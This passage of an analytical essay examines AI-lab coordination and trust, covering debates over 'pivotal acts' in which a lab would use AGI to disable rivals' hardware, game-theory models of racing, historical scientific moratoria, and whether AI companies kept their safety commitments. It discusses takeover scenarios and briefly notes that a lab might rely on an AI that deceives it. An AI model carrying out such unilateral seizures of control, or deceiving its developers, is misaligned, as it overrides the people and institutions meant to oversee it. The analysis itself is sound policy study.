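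Rivals would find out about the plan, partly because staff move between labs. They would then race harder, both to keep some control over the future and to make sure their own ideas about safety won. They would also fear for their property, and even for their physical safety, since an attack on their hardware could go wrong. Critch thought frightened labs would take more risks, making an AI disaster more likely.

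In a follow-up post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch (2022) adds a chief executive's worry that developers who are willing to attack other companies for the greater good may one day decide that the greater good requires attacking their own.

These are predictions, and Critch gives no example of a lab that suffered these effects. The claim about distrust inside the team seems the weakest, since armies and intelligence agencies often remain cohesive despite their hostile aims, although they also have military discipline and secrecy laws, which a company lacks. The claim about rivals is stronger because it requires only that people dislike the prospect of someone destroying their work.

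Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build unsafe AGI. He disagrees that the leading lab has to deal with those projects itself. Long before it has AGI, the lab will probably develop other surprising capabilities. It can show them to influential outsiders who hadn't believed they were possible, and those outsiders can help bring in regulation.

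He also thinks humanity should have an emergency means of shutting down hardware, in case an AI gets loose or an irresponsible country is building one unsafely. But he opposes AI developers planning to build and use it themselves, partly because a lab would be relying on an AI that might be deceiving it. Such a plan would also alarm everyone else. Most shopkeepers are glad that the fire brigade can break down their door, but they would be alarmed if a rival shop kept an axe for the same purpose.

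### Jokes that may not be jokes

Critch often heard people at events for effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities that have long worried about AI, say that some lab should destroy the world's chip factories as soon as it had AGI. When he pressed them, some said they didn't mean it, but at least a dozen others did. Critch wanted people to stop making such jokes because a listener who doesn't realise the speaker is exaggerating could be badly frightened.

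A rival can reasonably take some notice of these jokes. Suppose it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a lab has such a plan, and that staff at a lab with one would make these jokes twice as often as staff at a lab without one. After hearing one joke, the rival should raise its estimate to about 18 per cent. A denial would hardly lower the estimate, since a lab that had the plan would deny it too.

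### "Total Tech Wars"

The economist Robin Hanson had made a similar point in November 2008, in a post called "Total Tech Wars". The post was part of a long debate with Yudkowsky, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Yudkowsky imagined a state one day ahead of its rivals in running simulated human researchers on computer chips. Within a couple of hours, those researchers might be thinking a million times faster than people. The state could share its methods with everyone, but it would have to trust that no partner was hiding a way to run its own researchers ten times faster still.

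Hanson replied that people can see any new technology as a war, because some will gain more than others and some may lose. If one side believes that the other wants total victory and that compromise is impossible, it will refuse to cooperate and will tolerate little internal dissent. A total war therefore exists as soon as any large group believes that it does. Hanson asked people not to treat others' talk of total war as strong evidence that they intended one, and not to talk in ways that others could reasonably take as such evidence.

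Yudkowsky found the phrase "total tech war" inflammatory and preferred "winner take all". He thought whether AI fit that description depended on the technology, not on what people believed about it. In his view, if progress is smooth, no developer will dominate even if they all keep their work to themselves. If it is somewhat steeper, one developer will pull ahead unless they all share. If it contains cliffs, whoever makes the next discovery will at least have the option of taking over, no matter how much developers shared beforehand. He thought expectations could be self-fulfilling only in the somewhat steeper case, and that AI progress would contain cliffs.

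Hanson answered that anything can look like winner-take-all if people expect others to see it that way. He said Yudkowsky would need a very good additional argument to show that AI was far more winner-take-all than any earlier technology, and that he hadn't yet seen one.

Their disagreement matters for trust between labs. If AI progress is gradual, openness protects everyone, but if one lab can suddenly pull far ahead, a competitor that shares everything and keeps every promise may still end up at its mercy. So far the leading labs have tended to overtake one another within months, which fits Hanson's view better but is only weak evidence against a sudden jump later.

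Yudkowsky also pointed out that a developer that could take over wouldn't have to hurt anyone or tell them how to live. That is true, but it does little to reassure a rival that can't see what the developer intends.

### How the threat changes a rival's choice

The assurance game gives a rough idea of how much damage such a threat could do. With the payoffs used earlier, where the value of holding back alone, S, is 0, a lab should hold back if it is more than 67% sure that its rival will.

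Suppose that Lab B would forcibly close Lab A if it won, lowering Lab A's S to −2. If Lab A holds back while Lab B defects, it now ends up 4 worse off than if it had defected too, compared with 2 before. The trust it needs rises to 4/(1 + 4), or 0.80. If Lab A is 75 per cent sure that Lab B will hold back, it would have held back before but will now defect. A lab with four equally trustworthy rivals, all of whom must hold back, now needs to be about 95 per cent sure of each, up from about 90 per cent.

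This slightly exaggerates the effect, because Lab A might lose the race even if it defected. If both labs race and Lab A loses half the time, its payoff for mutual defection, P, falls from 2 to 1, and the threshold is 0.75. If forcible closure reduced P by as much as it reduces S, the threshold would return to 0.67. So the threat discourages restraint only to the extent that holding back makes a lab more likely to lose.

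Lab A also has reason to doubt that Lab B will keep an agreement. A lab that accepts Yudkowsky's argument thinks that joint restraint only delays the danger. Suppose it values mutual restraint at 2.5 instead of 4, and its other payoffs stay the same. Defecting against a restrained rival is still worth 3, so the lab is now in a prisoner's dilemma and will defect however much it trusts the other side. Lab A therefore has less trust in Lab B than before, although it needs more.

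A gentler version of the plan might have the opposite effect. A commenter on Critch's first post proposed a contract in which every developer agrees to stop if the first to build AGI asks it to, and the winner agrees to treat the others well. The winner would then need force only against developers that had refused to cooperate. This is close to OpenAI's promise to stop and assist. It would raise S for the losers, provided they believed the winner would keep its promise, although by then they could not enforce it.

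### Is acting alone likelier to work?

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, made the most important objection to Critch. He accepted that planning a pivotal act would cause problems, but said the plans should be compared by how likely they are to prevent extinction. He thought a single group was "multiple orders of magnitude" more likely to succeed than the world's governments acting together, even after allowing for how others would react. His main evidence was that governments hadn't banned gain-of-function research (experiments that can make viruses more dangerous), although its dangers are easier to understand than AI's and there is less money in it.

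Critch replied that Wentworth was ignoring the preparation a pivotal act requires. A group would need years to prepare, he argued, and would frighten other labs and institutions in the meantime. Wentworth said he had already taken this into account. Neither of them put numbers on the comparison.

Suppose that planning drastic action alone halves the chance of an adequate international agreement, and that the chance stays halved if the plan fails. If the chance of agreement would otherwise be 1 per cent, the plan is worth pursuing if it has more than about a 0.5 per cent chance of success. If the chance of agreement would otherwise be 50 per cent, the plan needs more than about a 33 per cent chance. These thresholds are too low, because they ignore the possibility that a failed pivotal act could cause a catastrophe of its own.

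The main question is therefore how likely an agreement is to succeed. Wentworth's claim can be true only if the chance is at most 1 per cent, because "multiple orders of magnitude" means a factor of at least 100 and no plan can have more than a 100 per cent chance of success.

About a year later, Wentworth partly conceded the point. He wrote that he should probably lose some credit for his prediction, though not necessarily much. There was still no ban on research into more capable AI, and he didn't expect one, but the world had moved marginally closer to governments stopping it. Even a small change can matter a lot. If the chance of an agreement rose from 0.1 per cent to 5 per cent, a lone group could be at most 20 times as likely to succeed as an effort to reach one, down from 1,000 times.

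Others doubted that acting alone was as easy as Wentworth supposed. One commenter asked what the group would do after destroying the chips, when every government would regard it as an enemy and countries would rebuild their factories in a far more hostile mood. The group would have to defend itself against armies, and then govern the whole world or persuade it to keep the ban. An AI that could safely do all that might be nearly as hard to build as one that solved the safety problem completely, whereas the plan was supposed to be attractive because it needed less than a complete solution. Wentworth agreed that the group would also have to prevent anyone from making new chips, but he thought it might manage this without military power.

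### Would labs race anyway?

Another commenter didn't believe that plans for pivotal acts had much effect on racing, because labs already had more than enough reasons to race. Labs want profit and prestige, and some are afraid of what a careless competitor might build.

In the assurance game, this objection holds for some labs but not others. If Lab A puts the probability that its rival will hold back at 0.30, it will defect whether the threshold is 0.67 or 0.80. The threat changes Lab A's choice only if that probability is between the two thresholds. If trust among the frontier labs is already very low, talk of pivotal acts probably does little extra damage for now. It would do more if the labs were close to an agreement, because a small loss of trust could then prevent it.

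A lab that is going to race anyway also has to decide how careful to be. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, teams take bigger risks when there is more enmity between them, and a lab that expects the winner to shut it down by force has a good reason for enmity. So even if the threat doesn't make more labs race, it could make the race more dangerous.

### The unilateralist's curse

One commenter made a more moderate proposal, agreeing that nobody should found a company to commit a pivotal act, but thinking that good people who care about the world should commit one if they happen to be able to. The commenter argued that this norm needn't speed up the race, because bad people would seize power whatever the norm was, and good people should be equally happy for any other good person to act. The commenter saw a risk that a team would act before it was sure its AI was safe, but thought the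 team could deal with that by weighing the pros and cons in the ordinary way, and asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to be biased.

There is reason to expect the wrong team to act, even if no team is biased. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) considered several agents who want only the common good and could each take a step that affects everyone. If each relies on its own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best, which they called the unilateralist's curse.

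Suppose a pivotal act would do more harm than good, and each group able to carry it out has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking otherwise. With one group, the chance that someone acts is 10 per cent. With five it is 41 per cent, and with ten it is 65 per cent. The groups that judge correctly hold back, but that doesn't stop another group from acting.

*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the similar "winner's curse" at auctions. The winner may well have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. Experienced bidders allow for this by bidding less than their own estimate.

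Groups that can each act alone could allow for the chance that one of them overestimates the benefit of acting. Suppose an act's true value is −1, and each group's estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A single group would wrongly see a benefit 16 per cent of the time, but the chance that at least one of five would do so is 58 per cent. To get back to 16 per cent, each of the five would have to refuse to act unless it estimated the benefit at more than about 0.8. That works only if all five keep to this threshold, since any one of them can act without the others.

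Bostrom and colleagues instead propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage anyone from acting alone. A group might discuss the act with the others, put it to a vote or defer to them. The table compares three rules for five groups, each with a 10 per cent chance of misjudging an act, whether harmful or beneficial.

| Rule | Chance that a harmful act goes ahead | Chance that a beneficial act doesn't |
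|---|---|---|
| Any one group may act | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of the five must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring unanimity creates the opposite problem, since the most mistaken group can then block a good act. A majority vote does far better than either unanimity or letting any one group act alone. But these figures assume that the groups make mistakes independently. If they have all read the same books and hired from the same places, they may all make the same mistake, and a vote won't help much.

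*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that the historical record doesn't support the principle of conformity, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. Some whistleblowers and dissident scientists were right to ignore their colleagues, but most of them could have done only limited harm if they were wrong, and others could have corrected them later. Nobody could easily correct a group that had used a powerful AI to shut down everyone else's.

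The same arithmetic also supports part of Yudkowsky's case. If six developers can build a dangerous AI and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly believing that its own is safe, the chance that at least one causes a disaster is 47 per cent. A rule against acting alone would therefore have to cover building dangerous AI as well as pivotal acts, which brings back the problem of getting everyone to agree.

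### Many actors instead of one

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch agrees that humanity needs to make a large change of course, but he proposes that several states and companies each make part of it, rather than one actor making it alone. He calls this a pivotal process. As an example, he imagines a much more secure internet, together with a network of devices that could disable hardware running a rogue AI. Different institutions would design the devices, build them and install them in different countries.

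He gives three reasons for preferring this. The world would change gradually, which is safer than changing all at once. Nobody would alarm others by seeming to plan a takeover. And no lab would have to recruit people who think like "villains", a term he borrows from Wentworth. He claims only that this is safer and more practical to attempt, not that humanity will succeed.

Yudkowsky wasn't persuaded that the process was any less frightening. He asked who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to a country that refused. He said that he had talked about destroying GPUs to be frank about how scary such things are, and that it is easy to make a plan sound milder by leaving it vague.

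He has a point, because any system strong enough to stop every rogue AI would give great power to whoever ran it. Another commenter warned of false alarms, especially if a system in one country flagged a rogue AI in another. But splitting control between several states makes an important difference to trust, because each can refuse to take part if it thinks the others are abusing the system, whereas nobody has a veto over a lab that acts alone.

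Some of Critch's critics liked the idea of pivotal processes but worried about making it shameful to discuss pivotal acts. They argued that even if there is only a 10 per cent chance that humanity will need such an act, people will handle it better after years of open debate than if they improvise at the last minute. One critic added that a careful lab that has to consult everybody will be slower than a careless one. The call for open debate clashes with Hanson's advice to be careful how one talks about technological war. Perhaps the best compromise is to discuss pivotal acts publicly and seriously and to say plainly whether one supports them, since this gives rivals better information than silence or jokes.

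Commenters also discussed a mixed plan, in which a lab would build safe AGI, try to persuade governments to act, and shut down the other projects itself only if that failed. The lab would decide for itself when persuasion had failed, and the person who proposed the plan noted that it could easily turn into the original one. Rivals would have almost as much reason to fear it as the original plan.

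Critics of pivotal acts object that a small group would be choosing everyone's future. Defenders reply that the group could end the immediate danger and then hand the larger decisions to some fairer process, without locking in its own values. That is the right thing to promise, but a group that meant to keep the power would promise the same, and nothing would bind the group afterwards.

### Enforcement by governments

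In a March 2023 *TIME* article quoted by Futurism, Yudkowsky called for shutting down all the large computer clusters that train the most powerful AI systems. He wanted governments to agree on a worldwide ban, apply it to their own armed forces and be prepared to use military force against a data centre that broke it.

The proposal is at least as drastic as many pivotal acts, but it would affect trust differently because governments would announce the rule in advance and a lab could avoid the force by obeying it. A lab planning a pivotal act would shut down its rivals no matter how careful they had been.

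The assurance game shows why that matters. If governments impose a penalty of 1 on any lab that defects, T falls from 3 to 2 and P from 2 to 1, while S stays at 0 because a lab that holds back is not penalized. The trust needed then falls from 0.67 to 0.33, or to 0.50 if governments catch only half of the labs that defect. Threatening to penalize labs that break the rules therefore makes restraint easier, unlike threatening whoever loses the race, which makes it harder.

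Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) described an arrangement that needs no treaty in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI. They expect that if one state tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

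Such a threat could deter a state from planning a pivotal act, because the state would expect to lose its project before it could act. But each state would decide for itself when a rival had gone too far, so the unilateralist's curse would apply again. If five states each had an independent 10 per cent chance of mistaking a harmless project for a bid for dominance, there would be a 41 per cent chance that at least one would attack it. Yudkowsky's treaty could reduce this risk by having its members judge together, but states would first have to agree to sign it.

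Neither proposal removes all fear. A lab whose country hadn't signed the treaty, or whose government was the likely target of sabotage, would have much the same reason to hurry or hide as a lab facing a hostile competitor. Openness helps mostly because the people affected can read the proposal, argue with it and change their behaviour in time.

### Have these plans changed what labs do?

There is very little evidence that AI labs have reacted to one another's plans for drastic unilateral action, or "pivotal acts". Critch wrote in 2022 that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not seem to believe in pivotal acts. If he was right, none of these leading labs had such a plan for the others to react to, so his prediction about their reactions was still untested.

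The closest thing to evidence concerns a more general fear. In a 2017 email that came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, two of the company's founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, told Musk that OpenAI aimed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" and that they shared his concern that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create one. So fear of what a rival might do if it won helped motivate a frontier lab, as Critch and Hanson would expect. But the email doesn't mention any plan by DeepMind for a pivotal act, and people can fear domination by a rival that has no such plan.

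The public proposals for enforcement don't seem to have slowed anyone down either. Labs kept training larger models after Yudkowsky's article, and no frontier lab appears to have said that the article changed its plans. A few months after *Superintelligence Strategy* came out, Wang joined Meta to lead its effort to build superintelligence.

Researchers could test the central claim fairly cheaply by adapting the 2026 race experiment. In some pairs, the winner could take everything the loser had earned, and both players would know this from the start. If Critch is right, these players should choose unsafe development more often than players in the other pairs, even in rounds when neither is ahead.

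## Have scientists held a shared line before?

Scientists have sometimes agreed to hold back work they thought was dangerous, and people on both sides of the AI debate cite the results. Such agreements are rare. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six cases somewhat like AI development in which private actors tried to coordinate with little government involvement. The best known concern nuclear fission and recombinant DNA.

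### Keeping fission secret

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If every neutron that hit an atom knocked out two more, a small amount of material could release enormous energy. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. As the historian Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*, leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work and suspected that he wanted to make money from his patent on it.

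The question became urgent after German chemists discovered uranium fission in December 1938. Szilard, by then in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris on 2 February 1939. In the letter, which survives in their correspondence, he said that physicists in New York were discussing whether to stop publishing but had not decided, and that he would cable if they did. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, told Joliot about his own fission experiments without mentioning secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, so Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

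Szilard had more success elsewhere. Fermi hated the idea of secrecy but went along with the majority of his colleagues and delayed a paper. On 31 March the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, which would prove who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, a group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr joined despite doubting that it would work.

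Joliot replied that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already reported the Washington group's work. Szilard immediately explained that this was a misunderstanding, since the Washington group had seen a different and harmless release of neutrons. Joliot still decided to publish, and on 22 April *Nature* printed his team's estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but either number would make a chain reaction plausible.

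Joliot had promised nothing, so he wasn't strictly a defector, but his reasons would be familiar to an AI lab. He found it hard to believe everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting. If others published first, his team might lose both the credit and the money it needed to develop nuclear power. He also believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. On 19 April he wrote that he accepted an agreement in principle, but that it would have to cover every laboratory able to work on the question. He was asking for something like an assurance contract, but Szilard could offer only a list of people who had agreed so far.

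Szilard thought Columbia should stay silent even without the French. He reasoned that Joliot would eventually have to join, because Columbia would see Joliot's results while Joliot couldn't see Columbia's. But George Pegram, the senior physicist with the final say, decided that secrecy was hopeless, and Columbia published too.

Joliot's paper prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Katja Grace's study of Szilard, concludes that the paper caused several world powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. That may overstate the paper's influence. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, points out that Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction within about a week of one another once they knew about fission. Withholding the paper would probably have delayed these programmes,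 but other physicists would have raised the alarm before long.

Szilard tried again in 1940, when Europe was at war but the United States was still neutral. He held back his own paper on how to build a reactor. At Pegram's request, Fermi reluctantly withheld a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so is suitable for a reactor. German scientists later got this measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of.

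In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published a step on the route to plutonium because they hadn't noticed its connection to fission. Protests from other scientists helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuade journal editors to send him every paper on fission before printing it. Within a few weeks his committee controlled all American publication on the subject, without any help from the government. Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, before the German army overran France.

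Breit's plan dealt with two of Joliot's worries. Authors didn't have to trust one another to stay silent, because the editors wouldn't print a sensitive paper. Authors also expected to receive credit eventually, since Breit intended to publish the papers later with their original dates. But according to Ord, the secrecy itself led Soviet scientists to guess that America was working on a bomb, because the names of prominent physicists had disappeared from the journals.

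Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project somewhat, though MIRI's summary adds that this may not have mattered much, because the project fell far behind for other reasons. The physicists restricted only publication and continued the research, which led to the atomic bomb. The 1940 agreement is therefore a good precedent for labs that want to keep a dangerous method from outsiders, but a poor one for labs that want to slow down.

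### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the next case, scientists did stop experiments. In 1972 Paul Berg's group at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that causes cancer in some animals to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The next step was to put this combined, or "recombinant", DNA into living *E. coli*. Another scientist, Bob Pollack, worried about what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg dropped the experiment.

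A year later, Herbert Boyer described a method that made it much easier to combine DNA from any two organisms. Scientists at the meeting voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks. The Academy set up a committee under Berg, which in July 1974 called for a voluntary moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments.

Everyone kept to the moratorium, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015). It was fairly easy to keep because it covered three types of experiment and lasted only about seven months, until scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. Scientists also had little to gain from breaking it secretly, because they get credit for an experiment by publishing it.

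James Watson, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the structure of DNA, signed the letter calling for the moratorium but soon changed his mind. He and two other eminent biologists voted against the organisers' document at Asilomar. They lost, and the conference ended the moratorium and proposed safety rules for different kinds of experiment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, made these rules a condition of its grants, and other scientists followed them voluntarily. The rules grew looser as scientists learned more about the risks.

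The rules came under more strain once there was money in the field. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco were racing other groups to clone the gene for insulin, and used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH hadn't yet certified. They said they destroyed the results and started again, but the public didn't learn about it for months.

Grace thought in 2015 that caution had stronger support in this case than in AI, because the leaders of molecular biology led the moratorium themselves, while AI researchers rarely led action on AI risk. The 2026 letter from AI company employees suggests that this difference has narrowed, though few of those employees could stop a training run as Berg stopped his experiment.

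### Bird flu and gain-of-function research

H5N1 bird flu has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads from person to person. In 2011, two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets. This work is an example of gain-of-function research.

Critics feared an accident, or that someone would use the results to make a weapon. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments that might make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They extended it to about a year, and no one is known to have broken it. But Fouchier and Kawaoka had already done their most important experiments, and both published the results during the pause. They gave up much less by pausing than a competitor who was about to begin would have.

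The researchers ended the pause in January 2013, except where governments were still working out their rules. After that, the main decisions came from the US government:

- In October 2014, after several accidents in federal laboratories, it stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments on flu and two dangerous coronaviruses.
- In December 2017 it allowed funding again, subject to an extra review, and the Fouchier and Kawaoka groups later received permission to resume.
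- In May 2025 President Trump ordered a suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a new policy.

Wentworth used this research to argue that a group acting alone would be more likely to succeed than governments. He was right that governments hadn't banned it, but the American government had already withheld money from some of it for three years, so it had done more than his argument suggests.

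A funder that controls the money can still be slow to notice a breach. In 2021 the NIH said that EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit that paid for research on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, had failed to report promptly that mice infected with an altered virus became sicker than mice infected with the original. The progress report describing the result arrived about two years late. EcoHealth disputed the accusation. People also disagreed about whether the experiment counted as gain-of-function research, and a vague agreement between AI labs would invite similar disputes.

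### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

By 2018 most scientists agreed that nobody should yet start a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo, because any mistake could pass to later generations. Nobody had signed a promise, though. The organisers of a 2015 international summit had called it irresponsible to go ahead until the method was safe and society broadly agreed. In 2017 the US National Academies wrote that clinical trials might be permissible under strict conditions, which made the line less clear.

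In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A journalist had found his trial in a public registry shortly before. Several American scientists had already known about his plans, and some had objected privately, but none warned the public. His team wrote in its application for ethical approval that it hoped to stand out in an increasingly competitive field, a motive that will also be familiar from AI.

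Other scientists condemned the work, his university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. A Russian biologist who announced similar plans in 2019 doesn't appear to have carried them out. In terms of the threshold model, one defection wasn't enough to set off the next, probably because the first defector gained so little. But the punishment came too late to protect the children, and by late 2025 a few American start-ups were working towards editing embryos for use in pregnancy.

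### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life on Earth generally uses only one form of each. Mirror bacteria would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise them, and the bacteria could then spread unchecked through people, animals and plants.

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in the journal *Science*. Two of them wrote in Think Global Health that some of the group had spent years working towards the technology, which they thought could arrive in 10 to 30 years. Chemistry World reported that the group opposed creating mirror bacteria unless "compelling evidence" emerged that they would be safe, a position that puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build them.

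Scientists give up very little by agreeing not to create mirror life. NTI's *Risky Business* argues that mirror life has no practical benefit, although single mirror molecules might make more stable drugs. Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror life with nuclear weapons, which gave countries a strategic advantage and already existed when experts warned about them. Nobody has built a mirror bacterium, so no company or army would have to give one up.

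The line against creating mirror life has held so far, but it hasn't faced a real test because nobody yet knows how to cross it. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life is growing, as quoted in BBC Science Focus. Laboratories have already built several of the parts, including enzymes that copy mirror-image genetic material, and further progress could put a mirror organism within reach of more people. As laboratories build more of these parts for other research, a rule against only the final step of making an organism would leave less time to catch someone who meant to take it. A rule against building the parts would give more warning but would also block useful chemistry.

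Good intentions wouldn't be enough either. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) notes that a technical report on mirror life covers both accidental and deliberate routes to disaster. The 38 scientists can persuade colleagues and funders, but their recommendation isn't binding.

### The cases compared

| Case | What people agreed to hold back | How a breach would show | Who broke ranks | What followed |
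|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Publication of results | In journals | Joliot, who had promised nothing | Columbia published, and scientists alerted the British and German governments |
| Fission, 1940 | Publication without a committee's approval | Editors would see the paper first | Nobody known | American results stayed secret, and research continued |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Certain experiments | In journals, or through colleagues | Nobody | Safety rules became a condition of funding |
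| H5N1 flu, 2012–13 | Experiments on transmissibility | In journals, or through funders | Nobody known | Work resumed, with later US funding suspensions |
| Gene-edited babies, 2018 | Pregnancies with edited embryos (no signed promise) | Someone involved would have to reveal it | He Jiankui | Prison for He, and stricter Chinese law |
| Mirror life, since 2024 | Building a mirror organism | In journals and grant applications | Nobody so far | No binding agreement |

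Restraint held best when it was narrow and temporary, or when someone controlled the journals or the funding. The Center on Long-Term Risk's study similarly found that self-governance is more likely when the field is small, when respected scientists and gatekeepers such as journals support it, and when the government looks ready to step in. There are too few cases to tell how much each factor matters.

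### How AI differs

A frontier lab that pauses could lose billions of dollars and its lead, whereas a biologist who joined the 1974 moratorium lost a few months' work. Investors and customers pay for most of the lab's work, so no funder like the NIH can make safety rules a condition of a grant. Governments could impose such rules by passing laws or controlling the supply of advanced chips.

There are far fewer frontier AI labs than there were molecular biologists in 1974. This makes it easier to bring them all together, but a pause also depends more on each one taking part. If one small laboratory had ignored the 1974 moratorium, the others could have condemned it and continued their pause. With AI, the other labs might end a pause that the leading lab ignored, to avoid falling too far behind. Individual scientists also have less power in a company. If a researcher refuses to work on a dangerous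 model, the company may give the job to someone else.

Apart from new data centres, AI work is easier to hide, mainly because a lab doesn't need to publish it. He Jiankui had to reveal the gene-edited twins to become famous for them, but an AI lab could secretly train a model during a pause and use it to speed up its own research. The Soviets learned something when American physicists stopped publishing on fission in 1940, but outsiders would learn little from a similar silence at a frontier AI lab, because these labs already keep many of their methods secret.

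Ord estimates that even with security like that at the wartime Los Alamos bomb laboratory, an AI project's key ideas would reach rivals between about two months and two years after a breakthrough. Leaks that fast could erode a cheating lab's lead, but a leak after a year would come too late to help enforce a six-month pause.

The biggest difference may be that AI becomes more useful as it becomes more dangerous. Mirror bacteria offer almost nothing in return for the risk. With recombinant DNA, scientists could use weakened bacteria and sealed laboratories to reduce the danger while keeping most of the benefit. In AI, the skill at writing software that makes a model valuable to a business can also help it break into computers. Safeguards can partly separate the benefit from the danger, but a pause on the most capable models would also hold back the most valuable ones. Developers therefore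 become more tempted to defect as restraint becomes more important.

An AI agreement would therefore be more likely to hold if it resembled the 1974 moratorium. Labs would stop one kind of training run for a few months while outsiders finished a test for its dangers. An open-ended halt to all frontier training would be closer to what Szilard asked of Joliot, who had rivals close behind him, money at stake and no proof that everyone else would stop.

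## Have AI companies kept their promises?

It is often hard to tell whether an AI company has broken a safety promise, because few of the promises specify what would count as a breach, and usually only the company itself has been able to check.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to look for dangers in their models by attacking them (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) and report publicly on what their models can do.

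A company could keep the commitments while doing fairly little. The first seven companies applied them only to models more powerful than any yet released, so a company could skip the tests on a model that only matched its best rival's. The companies that joined in September applied them to any model more powerful than their own best. None of the eight commitments names a test result that would oblige a company to hold a model back.

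Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company rewards outsiders who find flaws, and searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on a question if its publications showed that it had kept its promise, and 0 otherwise. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent.

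That doesn't mean the companies broke 47 per cent of their promises, because they had promised to publish evidence only in the commitment on public reporting. The average score for guarding model weights was only 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero, but companies have good reason to keep their security measures secret, and some signatories develop few models of their own. The scores can also overstate how well a company is doing, because it gets full marks for having a practice even if it carries it out badly.

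The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers. They may be more careful than the other companies, or they may just have more staff to write about safety. Wang and colleagues conclude that the main flaw was in the design of the commitments, since the White House created no way to monitor what companies did.

### The Seoul commitments

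At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies each promised to set thresholds at which the risk from a model would become intolerable. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds (quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025).

However, each company sets its own thresholds and decides for itself whether a model has crossed them. Outsiders could be sure of a breach only if a company announced that a model was too dangerous and then released it anyway.

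The promise to publish a safety framework was much easier to check. The deadline was a summit in Paris in February 2025, but eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, still had no published framework when *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* came out that November.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve existing frameworks against risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best practice of each of its peers would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could have promised much more without inventing new practices. The grades measure the quality of the promises, so a company with a low score may still have kept every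 promise it made. Stelling and colleagues found the frameworks' wording so vague that it was hard to tell whether companies had kept their commitments.

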